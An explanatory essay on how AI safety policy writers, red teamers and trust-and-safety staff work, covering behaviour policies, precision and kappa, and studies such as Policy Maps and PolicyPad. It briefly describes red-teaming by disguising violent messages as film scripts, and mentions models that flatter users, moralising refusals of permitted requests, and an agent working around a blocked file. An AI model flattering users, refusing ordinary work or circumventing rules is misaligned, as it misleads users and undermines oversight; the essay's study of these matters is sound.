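# How AI Safety Policy Writers, Red Teamers and Trust-and-Safety Staff Work

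## The jobs, the basic terms and the evidence

Companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, employ people to limit the harm those models do. Policy writers set out how a model should respond to different kinds of request. Red teamers attack the model to find failures before outsiders do. Trust-and-safety staff deal with misuse and harmful content once the product is in public use. Titles vary between companies, and one person may do two of these jobs. The work is also new. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of a policy-writing tool with 12 specialists at Apple, ten of whom had worked on generative AI safety policy for less than a year.

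*Policy Maps* gives an example of the decisions these people have to make. An imaginary feature summarizes a user's incoming text messages. One message describes a picture of a bloody woman holding a chainsaw, and the sender adds that they found it inspiring and want to remake the shot. The model could include the blood in its summary, mention violence only in general terms, add a warning, or refuse to summarize the message. None of these is obviously right, because the sender may be a film student, the recipient may be nine years old, and the model usually has no way to tell.

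### Who does what

A policy writer's main product is a behaviour policy, which sets out in writing the rules, guidelines and aims for how a language model should respond. In the Apple example, the rule for the chainsaw message is to allow violence but leave out graphic details. Writers also build harm taxonomies, which are lists of harm categories with definitions and examples. People use them to sort cases. A case is one user input together with the model's output, such as the chainsaw message and its summary. According to OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager*, an undated job advertisement for a writer on biological and chemical risk, the writer's taxonomies inform the model's training data, evaluation benchmarks and monitoring systems. A badly defined category can therefore cause problems in all three.

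Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or produce harmful output, so that someone can fix the failure. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2025), the US military coined the term for staff who played the enemy in war games, and computer security adopted it before AI companies did. A red teamer working on the summary feature would write violent messages as jokes, as film scripts, in other languages and in any other form they could think of, until a summary repeated the gore. They might also check whether the feature refuses to summarise something harmless. OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist*, another job advertisement, lists over-refusal among the things to test. The red teamer hands over tests, an assessment of how serious the failures are, and recommendations.

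Red teamers often summarize their results as an attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts judged to have produced a failure. If 30 of 200 hostile messages lead to a gory summary, the rate is 15%. Reading 200 summaries is tedious, so teams often use an LLM judge, a language model used to judge whether another model's output breaks a rule.

*The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) lists permanent employees, contracted experts, volunteers, crowd workers and end users as red teamers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds automated attackers, including language models. Security teams traditionally set a blue team against the red team, to defend the system and repair what the red team finds. Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China for *Organization Matters* (2025) and found that several of their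 organisations did not separate the two roles, so the same person might simulate the attack and propose the repair.

Trust and safety staff detect, investigate and act on misuse and harmful content in a live product. The field is older than generative AI. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it grew up around internet platforms and covers content moderation, platform rules and investigations, on matters from scams to child abuse. At an AI company, staff review material that includes user reports, conversations and escalations (cases passed up to someone with more authority), going by OpenAI's *Senior Operations Analyst, User Safety & Risk Operations* role. A similar OpenAI role in Dublin, *User Safety and Risk Operations Analyst*, also covers customers' appeals. Staff decide individual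 cases and look for patterns across them that other departments ought to know about.

Job advertisements describe the salaried jobs in this field but leave out the crowd workers who do some of the same testing. The pay ranges in OpenAI's advertisements for three San Francisco posts run from $198,000 to $335,000.

### How work passes from one job to the next

In principle the work runs in a loop. Suppose a policy writer forbids graphic details in summaries. A red teamer tests the rule and finds that summaries still include gore whenever the sender formats the message as a film script. The red teamer reports the message, the summary, the rule it broke and the harm it could do. Engineers retrain the model or add a filter, and the red teamer runs the same messages again. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes a tool for this last step, RAMPART, which turns red-team findings into repeatable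 tests.

Some weeks after the feature is released, a user complains that they ignored a threat from a former partner because the summary made it sound so mild. Trust-and-safety staff investigate and find that the model followed the policy, which required it to leave out the violent details. The fault is a policy gap, meaning a kind of model behaviour or request for which the policy gives no answer or the wrong one. (The complaint is invented, but one of the Apple specialists worried about the same thing and wrote a rule to keep threats visible.) The policy writer then adds an exception for threats against the recipient, and the red teamer tests the new rule.

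Companies describe roughly this process, though the order varies. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* set out five steps: define the problem, measure it, validate the approach, mitigate the risk, and keep measuring. In the validation step, outside mental health and safety experts review the definitions and policies before engineers train a model on them. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* mentions "policy vulnerability testing", in which the company's Safeguards team tests policy topics in depth with external experts. Companies can also revise a policy before a user comes to harm. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), about the company's public behaviour policy, lists public criticism, ambiguities that staff notice during testing, and new products among the triggers for an update.

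The loop also crosses departments. OpenAI advertises the policy writer's job in Safety Systems, the red teamer's in Intelligence and Investigations, and the operations analyst's in Trust and Safety. Gillespie and colleagues note that red teamers at other companies may belong to a responsible-AI, trust-and-safety or legal department. So the person who finds a failure often has to persuade someone in another department to fix it. OpenAI wants its red teamers to have experience of moving "from a finding to a decision, mitigation, or follow-up test", which suggests that findings don't automatically lead to action.

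### Three things called "policy"

The word "policy" has three meanings in writing about this work. In AI governance, a policy is a document in which a government, a non-profit or a company sets out broad principles for developing the technology. In reinforcement learning, a method of training systems by reward, a policy is the mapping from each situation to the action the system should take in it. Lam and colleagues distinguish both from the behaviour policy of a language model, which people write in ordinary language, like a governance policy, but use to determine what a model does in particular situations, like a policy in reinforcement learning.

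A usage policy sets a company's rules on what customers may do with its model. It is separate from the behaviour policy, and the same event can comply with one and breach the other. For example, a customer who runs stolen messages through the summary feature clearly breaches the usage policy, even if every summary is faultless. OpenAI makes the same distinction between its Model Spec, which covers how the model should behave, and its usage policies, which cover how people should use the products.

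### Precision, recall and kappa on ten cases

Before relying on an automatic checker, a team needs to know how often it flags text it shouldn't and how often it misses text it should flag. For example, a human reviewer might read ten summaries of violent messages and decide that four contain graphic details, while an LLM judge flags five of the same ten.

| | Judge flags the summary | Judge passes the summary |
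|---|---|---|
| Reviewer finds a violation | 3 | 1 |
| Reviewer finds no violation | 2 | 4 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly violations: 3 of 5, or 60%. Recall is the share of true violations that the judge flagged: 3 of 4, or 75%. It is easy to raise one by letting the other fall. A judge that flagged all ten summaries would have perfect recall but 40% precision. Whether false flags or missed violations matter more depends on what happens after the flag. If a person reviews every flagged summary, low precision means that person spends time on harmless ones. If the product blocks flagged summaries automatically, low precision means that users lose harmless messages.

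Both figures take the reviewer's word as the truth, and with a term as loose as "graphic details" a second reviewer might well have picked a different four. Cohen's kappa does without that assumption. It measures agreement between two raters, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. The reviewer and the judge agree on seven of the ten cases, so observed agreement is 0.7. The reviewer says "violation" 40% of the time and the judge 50%, so by luck alone they would both say it in 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of cases, and both say "no violation" in 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Chance agreement is therefore 0.5, and

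κ = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Correcting for chance matters because a checker can often agree with a reviewer without doing anything useful. A judge that never flagged a summary would still agree with the reviewer on six cases out of ten, but its kappa would be 0. Two members of the Apple team labelled 300 cases by hand and reached a kappa of 0.79. A high kappa doesn't show that either rater is right, since two people with the same blind spot can agree and both be wrong.

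### How researchers study the work

Much of the research on this work consists of interviews. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They preferred interviews to observation partly because interviewees can explain their choices. An observer would see which harms went into a test set but would have to guess why others were left out. However, people tend to make their past decisions sound neater than they were. To limit this, the team read each participant's published papers and dataset descriptions beforehand and asked about those.

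Observation, by contrast, picks up habits so familiar that nobody would think to mention them. But researchers have few chances to observe red teaming, because companies keep it confidential and academic teams usually do the same until they publish.

In a think-aloud session, a participant describes what they are doing as they use a tool, so a researcher can see where they hesitate and what they try next. Lam and colleagues ran hour-long think-aloud sessions by video call, with about half an hour spent using the tool. Half an hour on a prepared task gives little evidence of whether people would keep using the tool through a month of deadlines, and Lam and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have favored any new tool because their field has so few. The study also had no controlled comparison, so it cannot reliably measure how much the tool improves the resulting policies.

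Researchers also use workshops. Kelley and colleagues held six-hour workshops on five kinds of online harm with 43 experts from industry, academia and civil society. Workshops are better suited to studying where a field is heading than to documenting a participant's daily work. Job advertisements and company posts fill some of the remaining gaps, but they describe what a company wants done or what it wants readers to believe it does.

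### Why access is hard, and what that does to the evidence

In a 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues proposed a workshop at CSCW, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work. They observed that many researchers had studied related jobs such as content moderation and data labelling, but "few, if any" had investigated AI red teaming itself. This was partly because non-disclosure agreements forbid testers to talk about what they saw. The group was well placed to know, since it included the founder of Microsoft's AI red team and the person leading red-teaming efforts at OpenAI. Gillespie and colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, also complained that outsiders have little opportunity to study commercial red teams, and their own essay uses no internal Microsoft information. In May 2026, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* still described the details of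 red teaming as often undisclosed, but it based this on a 2024 survey.

Studies have appeared since the workshop proposal, and their recruitment figures show how hard it is to reach practitioners in industry. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues identified 107 suitable people, invited 76 and recruited 22, of whom 15 were PhD students. Three of the 16 industry practitioners they invited accepted, compared with 19 of the other 60 people. Industry practitioners were already scarce among the candidates because the team searched public datasets and papers, which would probably have missed testers whose companies keep their test sets private.

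Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks such as LinkedIn and WeChat and then asked them to suggest others, a method called snowball sampling. It can reach people who appear on no public list, but it draws on people who know one another. Lam and colleagues did their research at Apple, where all 12 of their participants worked. An outsider could hardly have recruited that group, but the results reflect one company's habits, and the participants were judging a tool their own colleagues had built.

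The three studies draw on 51 people in total. That is enough to show that a difficulty exists and explain how it arises, but far too few to tell how common it is across the industry. The studies are also older than their publication dates suggest. One of the dataset builders said LLM red teaming was about a year and a half old, counting from ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. That places the conversation around mid-2024, nearly two years before the paper came out.

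The gaps are also unlikely to be random. People under a non-disclosure agreement are the least free to take part in a study, so the public learns how the largest AI companies work mainly from what those companies choose to publish. Apart from the Apple study, the interview and tool studies don't name employers, so readers can seldom compare a company's description of its process with an employee's.

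## Writing rules for model behaviour

Apple's policy designers do most of their work in documents and meetings. When Lam and colleagues asked the 12 specialists in their tool trial how they normally design a policy, the specialists described shared documents, slide decks and, in six cases, discussions of difficult examples. In a meeting, designers might take a message like the one about the chainsaw, argue over what the summary should contain, and record the decision on a slide so that people can later see why the rule exists.

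Keeping the policies in sync gets harder as the company adds products. One specialist called it "a huge pain point", particularly when senior managers want to know the reasons for a rule. Another said there was often no single source of truth to show colleagues from other teams. If a team decides that summaries should keep threats visible, and corrects the policy document but not the slides, an engineer who works from the slides will keep building the old rule into the product.

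Collecting examples also takes a lot of manual work. The specialist who complained about syncing said the team had pulled up bug reports "here and there", with nothing to tie them together. Bug reports cover only failures that someone noticed and reported, so a policy built on them will deal best with failures people have already met. Another specialist called the examples that people bring to policy meetings "cherry-picked". A well-chosen message can show that a rule gives a bad result, but not how often it does.

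Often only the individual designers know which kinds of request a policy covers, and one of them said there was so much information that it was hard to tell whether they had covered everything. Adding a category was slow, and designers had to rely on either keyword matching or expensive data labelling. Keyword matching is cheaper but imprecise, since a word like "kill" appears in film reviews as well as threats.

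The interviews behind these accounts were short, because Lam and colleagues set aside ten minutes at the end of each session for both a survey and an interview. By then the specialists had spent half an hour using a tool meant to fix several of these problems, which may have made their complaints stronger. The sessions probably took place in 2024, judging by the models the tool ran on.

### Different features, different countries

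Apple's policy on violence varies by feature. "Most features have their own policy, even for the same kind of content," said one specialist, who saw the differences as the valuable part to capture. The policies should differ because leaving a violent detail out of a summary of someone else's writing may hide something the user needs to know, while adding one to a message drafted for the user could get the user into trouble. Another specialist wanted to start each new feature's policy from that of a similar older feature, which saves work but carries over the older policy's mistakes.

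Policies also vary by country. A specialist who worked on this said that local laws, regulations and sensitive topics differ, and described telling them apart as a central challenge. During the trial, two participants wrote conditions that depended on whether a case came from China or Canada, and one wanted stricter treatment of obscenities on a child's device. Such conditions are easy to write, but they only work if the system knows the user's location or age, which the text of a message usually doesn't reveal.

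Rules can vary by both feature and country, so a company with five text features in 20 countries has 100 combinations to maintain. A change to the definition of "graphic details" could affect all of them, which helps explain why syncing is difficult.

### Principles, rules and precedents

A policy writer who has decided how a model should summarize the chainsaw message still has to choose how to express that decision. One option is a broad principle, such as "spare people distressing detail, but tell them what they need to know". Another is a specific rule that if a text contains violence and graphic details, the model should summarize it without the graphic details. The writer can also keep a file of decided cases instead of stating a principle or rule, each with its approved summary, for the model to follow as precedents. Lam and colleagues compare this method to case law.

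The specific rule is the easiest to work through. It has two conditions, and the writer has to define both. An example in *Policy Maps* defines graphic details as explicit, vivid or highly realistic depictions of bodily functions or gore, whether the events are real or imagined. The words "or imagined" matter for the chainsaw message because without them a model could classify a staged photograph as containing no real gore. The table applies the rule to four invented or adapted messages.

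| Incoming message | Violence | Graphic details | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sender wants to restage a picture of a bloody woman with a chainsaw | Yes | Yes | The summary leaves out the blood |
| A former partner threatens to hit the recipient | Yes | No | None |
| A friend describes a wound reopening after surgery | No | Yes | None |
| A colleague moves a meeting to three o'clock | No | No | None |

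The surgery message describes no attack, so it doesn't meet the violence condition and the summary can be as graphic as the original. The writer could drop that condition and remove graphic details everywhere, but then a nurse whose colleague texts about a patient's wound would get a summary that leaves out the wound. Small changes in a rule's logic can greatly change what it covers. In the Apple trial, one specialist wanted a rule that kept threats visible when a message was threatening and also violent, graphic or interpersonal. The tool could join conditions only with "and", so the rule applied only to messages that were all four and would have missed a calmly worded threat.

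The broad principle covers the surgery message, the nurse and the threat without extra drafting because it leaves the model to make the hard judgements about what is distressing and what the recipient needs to know. Precedents avoid both the brittle conditions and the vague words, but someone still has to decide which resemblances matter. For example, a reporter's message about a bombing is gory, like the chainsaw message, but it is also about real danger, like a threat.

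In practice, companies mix the forms. OpenAI divides its Model Spec into hard rules, which no user or developer can override, and defaults, which they can. A hard rule applies when a user asks for help making a bomb, but a user who asks the model to roast them can generally override the default against abuse. For questions that no single rule settles, OpenAI lists considerations for the model to weigh. For instance, an AI agent deciding whether to act should prefer reversible steps and avoid nasty surprises, while still finishing the task in reasonable time.

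The Model Spec also contains short worked examples, usually with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer to the same request. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable answer supplies the plan, while the unacceptable one begins with the ethics of selling tobacco. A principle about assuming good intentions might not have been enough to show a model, or a new employee, that OpenAI considers the second answer a violation. OpenAI keeps the number of examples small and uses larger sets of tests to cover less common situations.

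Detailed rules are still useful for capable models. OpenAI argues that greater intelligence doesn't settle a disagreement about values, and that if the only rule is "be helpful and safe", people have nothing specific to dispute. Even a capable model also sees very little of the user's situation. OpenAI accepts that some of its rules compensated for the weaknesses of earlier models and became unnecessary as the models improved, such as an instruction to show working before giving the answer to a calculation.

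### When the model reads a word differently

Lam and colleagues take an example from earlier research, a rule that the model should suggest expert medical advice whenever a user asks a medical question. Its writer may have been thinking of someone asking what to do about their own symptoms. The rule doesn't define "medical question", so the model applies its own definition, which nobody on the policy team sees.

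A model that reads the term broadly will tell a student who asks how insulin works, for a biology essay, to see a doctor. If it reads the term narrowly, it will answer only the travel question when a user writes that their father's arm has gone numb and asks whether they should still set off on a long drive tonight. Both readings fit the words of the rule. The student will be annoyed and may complain, but the second user may never learn that the answer left out something important.

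The writer could define the rule as covering only requests for advice about a diagnosis, a drug, a supplement or a procedure, so that it doesn't apply to the student. That definition wouldn't clearly cover the numb arm, so the writer might add symptoms that a user mentions in passing, then test whether the new wording also covers someone who mentions a headache while asking for a film recommendation. A rule can go through several rounds of revision and testing.

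People differ over terms as much as models do. Two of the Apple specialists separately created a category for bullying. One defined it as abusive, hateful content aimed at an individual to make them feel bad, and the other as content that affects the user's mental health and state. The second definition could cover a gentle message about a death in the family. Both specialists were experienced and worked at the same company, but if they had only used the word "bullying" in a meeting, they might have thought they agreed.

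### The OpenAI workshops

*PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes 19 online workshops that OpenAI and outside researchers held from January to April 2024 to write rules for how a model should answer questions about mental health. OpenAI and its data partners recruited and paid the nine experts, all American clinicians, eight of them with doctorates in clinical psychology. The sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and at least one of the researchers attended and sometimes led them. This is a rare case of outsiders watching such work over months, though they watched invited specialists and not OpenAI's own policy staff.

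In the earlier weeks the clinicians mostly built a taxonomy. They read examples of what users might ask, proposed labels, argued about when to merge or split them, and assigned the examples to the resulting labels. Later they worked on rules. They reviewed proposals in a shared spreadsheet, suggested changes, merged rules that covered the same ground, and voted. The two tasks overlapped, because a group trying to write a rule for "distress" soon finds out whether its label for distress was any good.

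The clinicians spent a lot of time on wording. Feng, Cheong and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Prototyping for LLMs*, an earlier paper on the same workshops that didn't name the company or the subject, quote one as saying that wording the themes had taken up "the bulk of our time". Another thought crafting perfect model answers was a poor use of the session when the group could note what was right or wrong with the existing ones. The facilitators agreed that a language model could polish most of the phrasing afterwards, provided the experts had supplied enough of the substance.

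That is only partly convincing. The difference between a "medical question" and a "request for medical advice" decides who gets sent to a doctor, even though it looks like a matter of phrasing. A language model that tidies the clinicians' draft could change the meaning without anyone noticing. The clinicians had no way to tell which wordings made a difference, so they had to treat every word as though it might.

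The clinicians had no model that followed their draft rules, so they couldn't see how a rule would change its answers. For example, they decided that the model shouldn't play down a user's feelings. A therapist can sometimes play them down to good effect, but one clinician thought that a model would find it hard to judge when. A model that applied this rule too strictly might agree with an anxious user that a minor setback is a catastrophe. One clinician worried more generally that a sensible-looking rule "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". The clinicians had internet access and could have tried their ideas on a public chatbot, but the researchers never saw anyone do so. Feng and colleagues suggest that the clinicians were too busy, or didn't know that they could give some chatbots standing instructions.

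Discussion went better when the group had a scenario to work from, an example of a conversation a user might have with the model. In one scenario, a user had dark thoughts. One clinician said the model should ask how severe the thoughts were, how long they had lasted and what support the person had. A second suggested asking the user to rate how safe they felt from zero to ten, in case they couldn't reach a professional quickly. A third wanted the model to find out what the user could afford before recommending a therapist. None of these suggestions would follow from a principle such as "respond with empathy". The clinicians could also see from the scenarios when a problem deserved its own rule, because the same mistake kept coming up.

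In a group interview at the last workshop, all the experts said they enjoyed working together and found it productive, though complaining can be difficult in that setting. One clinician's reason, that other people raised points the clinician had never thought of, is more persuasive than the unanimous agreement.

### PolicyPad

Feng and colleagues built a tool, PolicyPad, to give policy writers the model they lacked. They showed early versions to the clinicians in the last three workshops and changed the design each time. The result looks like a shared online document with a private panel beside it. A group writes its rules in the document, and each member can use the panel to see how a model given those rules responds to a scenario.

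The panel uses Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, and gives it the group's draft as a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. After an edit, a member can have the model answer the same scenario again or continue the conversation to see how the model responds. When someone saves a version, PolicyPad generates new answers to all the scenarios, so the group can check whether a rule written for one has made the answer to another worse. Text in a separate drafting block is visible to the group but isn't sent to the model, so people can debate a proposal before trying it.

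Writers can also start with the reply they want and work back to a rule. They open a scenario for the whole group, rewrite the model's reply until they like it, and save it. A second language model then compares the two replies and proposes a rule that would have produced a reply closer to the rewritten one. The same model checks the draft against a short list of quality criteria, for example that the rules are clear and draw on real professional practice, but the group can overrule the model.

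The trial involved 22 people, 10 from mental health and 12 from law, in eight groups. It took place in 2025 at the earliest, since PolicyPad relies on o4-mini, which OpenAI released that April. Each group wrote one part of a policy with PolicyPad and another part with a simpler baseline tool, and the researchers varied the order. One part covered the model's conversational tone, and the other covered firm limits on what it may do. The groups had 25 minutes to draft each part.

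To check whether the groups' statements were new, the researchers compared each one with Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, the Model Spec, and a set of principles from earlier workshops with lawyers. They judged 40 of the statements written with PolicyPad (51.9%) to be novel, compared with ten of those written with the baseline (18.2%). Those figures imply that the groups wrote about 77 statements in total with PolicyPad and 55 with the baseline.

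Many of the new statements were about when the model should hand over to a person. One group of lawyers wanted it to answer questions about what a user can do, but to refer the user to a lawyer for questions about what they should do. A mental health group wanted it to hand over to a therapist once a conversation turned to structured treatments, such as exposure therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Other statements set out procedures. Several groups said the model should warn users early on that the conversation isn't confidential, and one wanted it to give crisis hotlines with very little surrounding text. Some lawyers wanted the model to find out which jurisdiction the user was in before answering fully.

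### How much the trial shows

A novel rule isn't necessarily a good one. Asking for the user's jurisdiction might prevent bad legal advice, or it might drive away someone who only wanted to know what a lease is. Such a rule would count as novel even if OpenAI had considered and rejected it. After the sessions, participants rated another group's policies for how important the points were and whether they agreed with them. The typical rating was 4 out of 5 for both tools on both questions, with no significant difference. The trial didn't demonstrate an improvement, but with so few raters and scores already near the top of the scale, it could have missed a modest one.

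The novelty judgments are shaky too. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, screened the statements using three differently worded definitions of novelty, and only those that met all three went to human raters. The two raters, both members of the research team, initially had a kappa of 0.41, well below the 0.79 the Apple pair reached on a different task. They settled most of their disagreements by discussion and counted the remaining two statements as not novel.

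So the figure of 51.9% could easily have been different with other raters. Random disagreement is a less likely explanation for the gap between the tools, because it should affect both sets of statements about equally. But that is only true if the raters didn't know which tool each statement came from, and Feng and colleagues don't mention hiding this from them when they describe the procedure.

Some of the extra novelty in the new rules may have come from the software, because the language model suggested rules and the baseline tool did not. Participants accepted every suggestion. One said that the suggestions put their thoughts into words, and another found even imperfect ones useful as a source of ideas. But the 100% acceptance rate also raises doubts about how closely participants checked the suggestions, since they had only 25 minutes and accepting a plausible sentence saved typing.

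Group members rarely challenged one another either. Feng and colleagues attribute this to politeness among people who may have just met, although half the groups included people who already knew each other. Comparing the groups' policies shows that the experts did disagree. Mental health groups differed over whether a model should act like a therapist, and legal groups over whether it should recommend actions. Some lawyers argued that the professional rules for lawyers don't apply to a machine and wanted to drop the criterion about professional practice. A company that consulted only one group might have mistaken its views for those of the whole profession.

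The comparison also provides little evidence about the problem that the workshops exposed, because both tools let people test their draft on the same model. The evidence for testing on a model is therefore observational. PolicyPad added built-in scenarios, quality criteria, shared rewriting of answers and suggested rules, and the trial can't separate their effects. With either tool, people noticed the model overstepping, for example by judging whether a risk was worth taking, then changed the policy and looked at the answer again. Being able to do this seems a clear advantage over a spreadsheet.

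A draft that works well in PolicyPad may produce different behaviour later. Testing rules in a system prompt shows how one model follows them when they are included in the prompt. Companies also train models on their policies, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model can learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in a new situation. PolicyPad can help a team catch a badly written rule early, but the team would still need to test the finished model.

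### How companies write and revise published policies

OpenAI's March 2026 account describes a much larger process than either study observed. Anyone at the company can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change. Dozens of people have written parts of the text, and staff from departments including research, product, safety, policy and legal approve the final updates. OpenAI says much of the writing involves translating existing internal work into something simpler and more consistent. It reports that people often reach real consensus once they write down a trade-off precisely enough to see what they disagree about. The two definitions of bullying at Apple suggest why this might happen, but no outside researcher has watched it happen at OpenAI.

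The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, usually up to about three months ahead of how they behave now. A model may therefore depart from it even when the rule is sound, because the model hasn't caught up, its training went wrong, or training never covered the situation. OpenAI says that it treats behaviour accidentally trained in against the Model Spec as a serious bug, and that it may fix either the model or the text. If a company always changed the text, the document would describe what its models already do instead of how the company wants them to behave.

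OpenAI also tests models against the document using Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios it released that covers as many of the document's statements as possible with a few examples each. The tests are partly meant to check whether models interpret the text as its writers intended, which the clinicians of 2024 had wanted to know about their own rules. A few examples per statement can reveal a gross misreading, but they are unlikely to catch a case like the numb arm.

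OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a post about an earlier update, announced a public repository for new versions and said that the company would no longer write a blog post about each one. Readers can compare the versions to see what has changed. The post also described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people outside the company reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI said that the results had led to some changes but didn't yet represent a broad range of views.

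OpenAI says, though, that the Model Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions, which matters for the PolicyPad result. Five of the ten mental health experts in that trial had also taken part in the OpenAI workshops, and they may have repeated advice that OpenAI had already received and perhaps adopted in an internal policy. The raters would have counted that advice as new because they could see only published documents.

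Anthropic's constitution began as a list of principles for training. In the method Feng and colleagues describe, a language model gives feedback on answers according to the principles, and that feedback supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. Some principles were very broad. One, adapted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, favours the response that "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". A policy writer could hardly predict from that sentence what a model would do with the chainsaw message, and the grading model has to interpret it thousands of times. The 2024 paper on the workshops describes a separate experiment in which a representative sample of Americans proposed and voted on statements for a constitution, and researchers then used that constitution to train a model.

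The PolicyPad comparison used the 2023 version of the constitution. By 2026 the document explained why Claude should act in certain ways as well as how. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) found in experiments on older Claude models that training on documents about the constitution helped reduce misbehaviour. If that holds for newer models, a policy writer's explanation of a rule helps shape the model's behaviour along with the rule itself. Apple's specialists had trouble giving their reasons when senior managers asked, and a company that trains on reasons would need to keep much better records of them.

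Microsoft is at an earlier stage. Microsoft AI released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation in September 2026. The draft is 37 pages long and should guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

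*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reported that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These priorities are firm but leave plenty of room for interpretation. If an agent can't open a file but finds another copy in a folder it has permission to read, somebody has to decide whether using that copy counts as working around a rule.

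Microsoft published the draft before using it in training. Consulting early helps because a sentence is easier to change than a trained model. But the people who respond, much like the nine clinicians, have to comment on rules without seeing what a model trained on them would do. They could paste the draft into a chatbot as standing instructions and try the case of the second file, which would at least show them how one model applies it.

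## Finding what a policy does not cover

Before testing a rule on a model, a policy writer has to think of a situation to test. People can send a language model any text, in any language and for any purpose, so nobody can list every situation in advance. Lam and colleagues compare a behaviour policy to a map. A map that showed every centimetre of the world would be too detailed to navigate by and immediately out of date, so mapmakers choose what to leave out. Policy writers make the same kind of choice but rarely write it down, so a colleague can't easily tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

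A catch-all rule such as "Block anything harmful" doesn't eliminate policy gaps. It applies to every message but produces the wrong result for some, which is also a gap. A team looking for gaps has to check what the model does with particular kinds of message as well as read the policy.

People find most gaps in a policy after something has gone wrong. A user files a bug report, a designer remembers an awkward case from an earlier product, or a failure becomes public. Lam and colleagues mention models that put agreeing with the user ahead of the truth, and models that gave racist and ableist assessments of résumés. Such failures keep surprising expert teams with good intentions.

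Some researchers now collect public complaints systematically. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) derives its harm categories from what users describe in Reddit posts, without reference to any existing taxonomy. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) groups user-reported risks by theme. Safety accounts for 6.39% of the reports, and harm from emotional reliance on a model for 0.47%. The second figure is a poor guide to how common such reliance is, because someone who depends on a chatbot for company may not see anything to report.

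### From a cluster of messages to a rule

Policy Projector, which the Apple specialists tried, lets designers look for gaps without waiting for a complaint. An embedding model takes a file of cases and turns each case's output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The tool reduces those numbers to two dimensions and plots each case as a dot, so cases with similar meanings usually land close together. Designers can overlay markers for their existing policies and for their concepts, which are named and defined categories such as "violence". A group of dots with no marker near it may be a gap.

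*Policy Maps* gives the example of an imaginary designer who notices a cluster of cases far from the rest, reads some of them, and finds that they concern disputed territories. No policy applies to them, and the nearest concepts are "Weapons" and "Terrorism". The designer could also have pressed a button to have a language model summarize what the existing concepts fail to capture, group the results, and propose a name and definition for each group.

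The designer defines a new concept, "Disputed Territories", and asks the tool for similar cases. A language model reads each case alongside the definition, answers yes or no, and gives a one-sentence reason. The tool returns ten candidates. Some concern historical conflicts, which the designer wants to exclude, so they narrow the definition to ongoing conflicts.

The designer then writes an if-then rule, which can use four actions: "block" refuses the request, "warn" puts a warning before the output, and "suppress" and "add" steer the model away from a concept or towards one. The rule for disputed territories adds a neutral stance, suppresses violence and warns the user that the output may be biased. The tool lists the matching cases and shows the rule's effect on them, and the designer can revise the rule or the concept and try again.

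The map can show clusters that don't exist in the original data, because it reduces so many numbers to two dimensions. Lam and colleagues advise drawing the map several times and trusting the patterns that persist. Designers can also ignore the map and read the cases in a table.

### Twelve specialists and 400 messages

For the Apple trial, Lam and colleagues loaded the tool with 400 emails and text messages written by human red teamers, each with a summary by Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. In the 60-minute sessions, the specialists spent five minutes looking for gaps in a safety taxonomy they had all seen at work, then five minutes looking for more with the tool, which already contained the taxonomy's categories. They then had five minutes to write a policy for one of the gaps and 20 minutes to write whatever else they wanted. The tutorial, survey and interview took up the rest of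 each session.

When they had only the taxonomy, eight of the 12 described gaps they knew about from past incidents at work. Four of those eight also criticized the taxonomy's design, for example because categories overlapped. The other four of the 12 thought the taxonomy was comprehensive and found no gaps. Once they had the tool, all 12 found gaps they had not named before.

That result is encouraging, but everyone used the taxonomy first and the tool second. People often think of something new when they spend another five minutes on a problem, and the specialists also had 400 concrete messages to read in the second round. A spreadsheet of the same messages might have given them much of the same benefit. The specialists rated finding gaps as easier with the tool than in their normal jobs, though some still found it hard.

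They used the tool in different ways. One looked for clusters far from any marker. Another noticed that the marker for conspiracy theories sat near controversial topics but far from disinformation, and took this as a sign that the definitions didn't fit together. A third used the table to find types of message that the model only sometimes refused to summarize. Reading a list of harm categories probably wouldn't reveal that kind of inconsistency.

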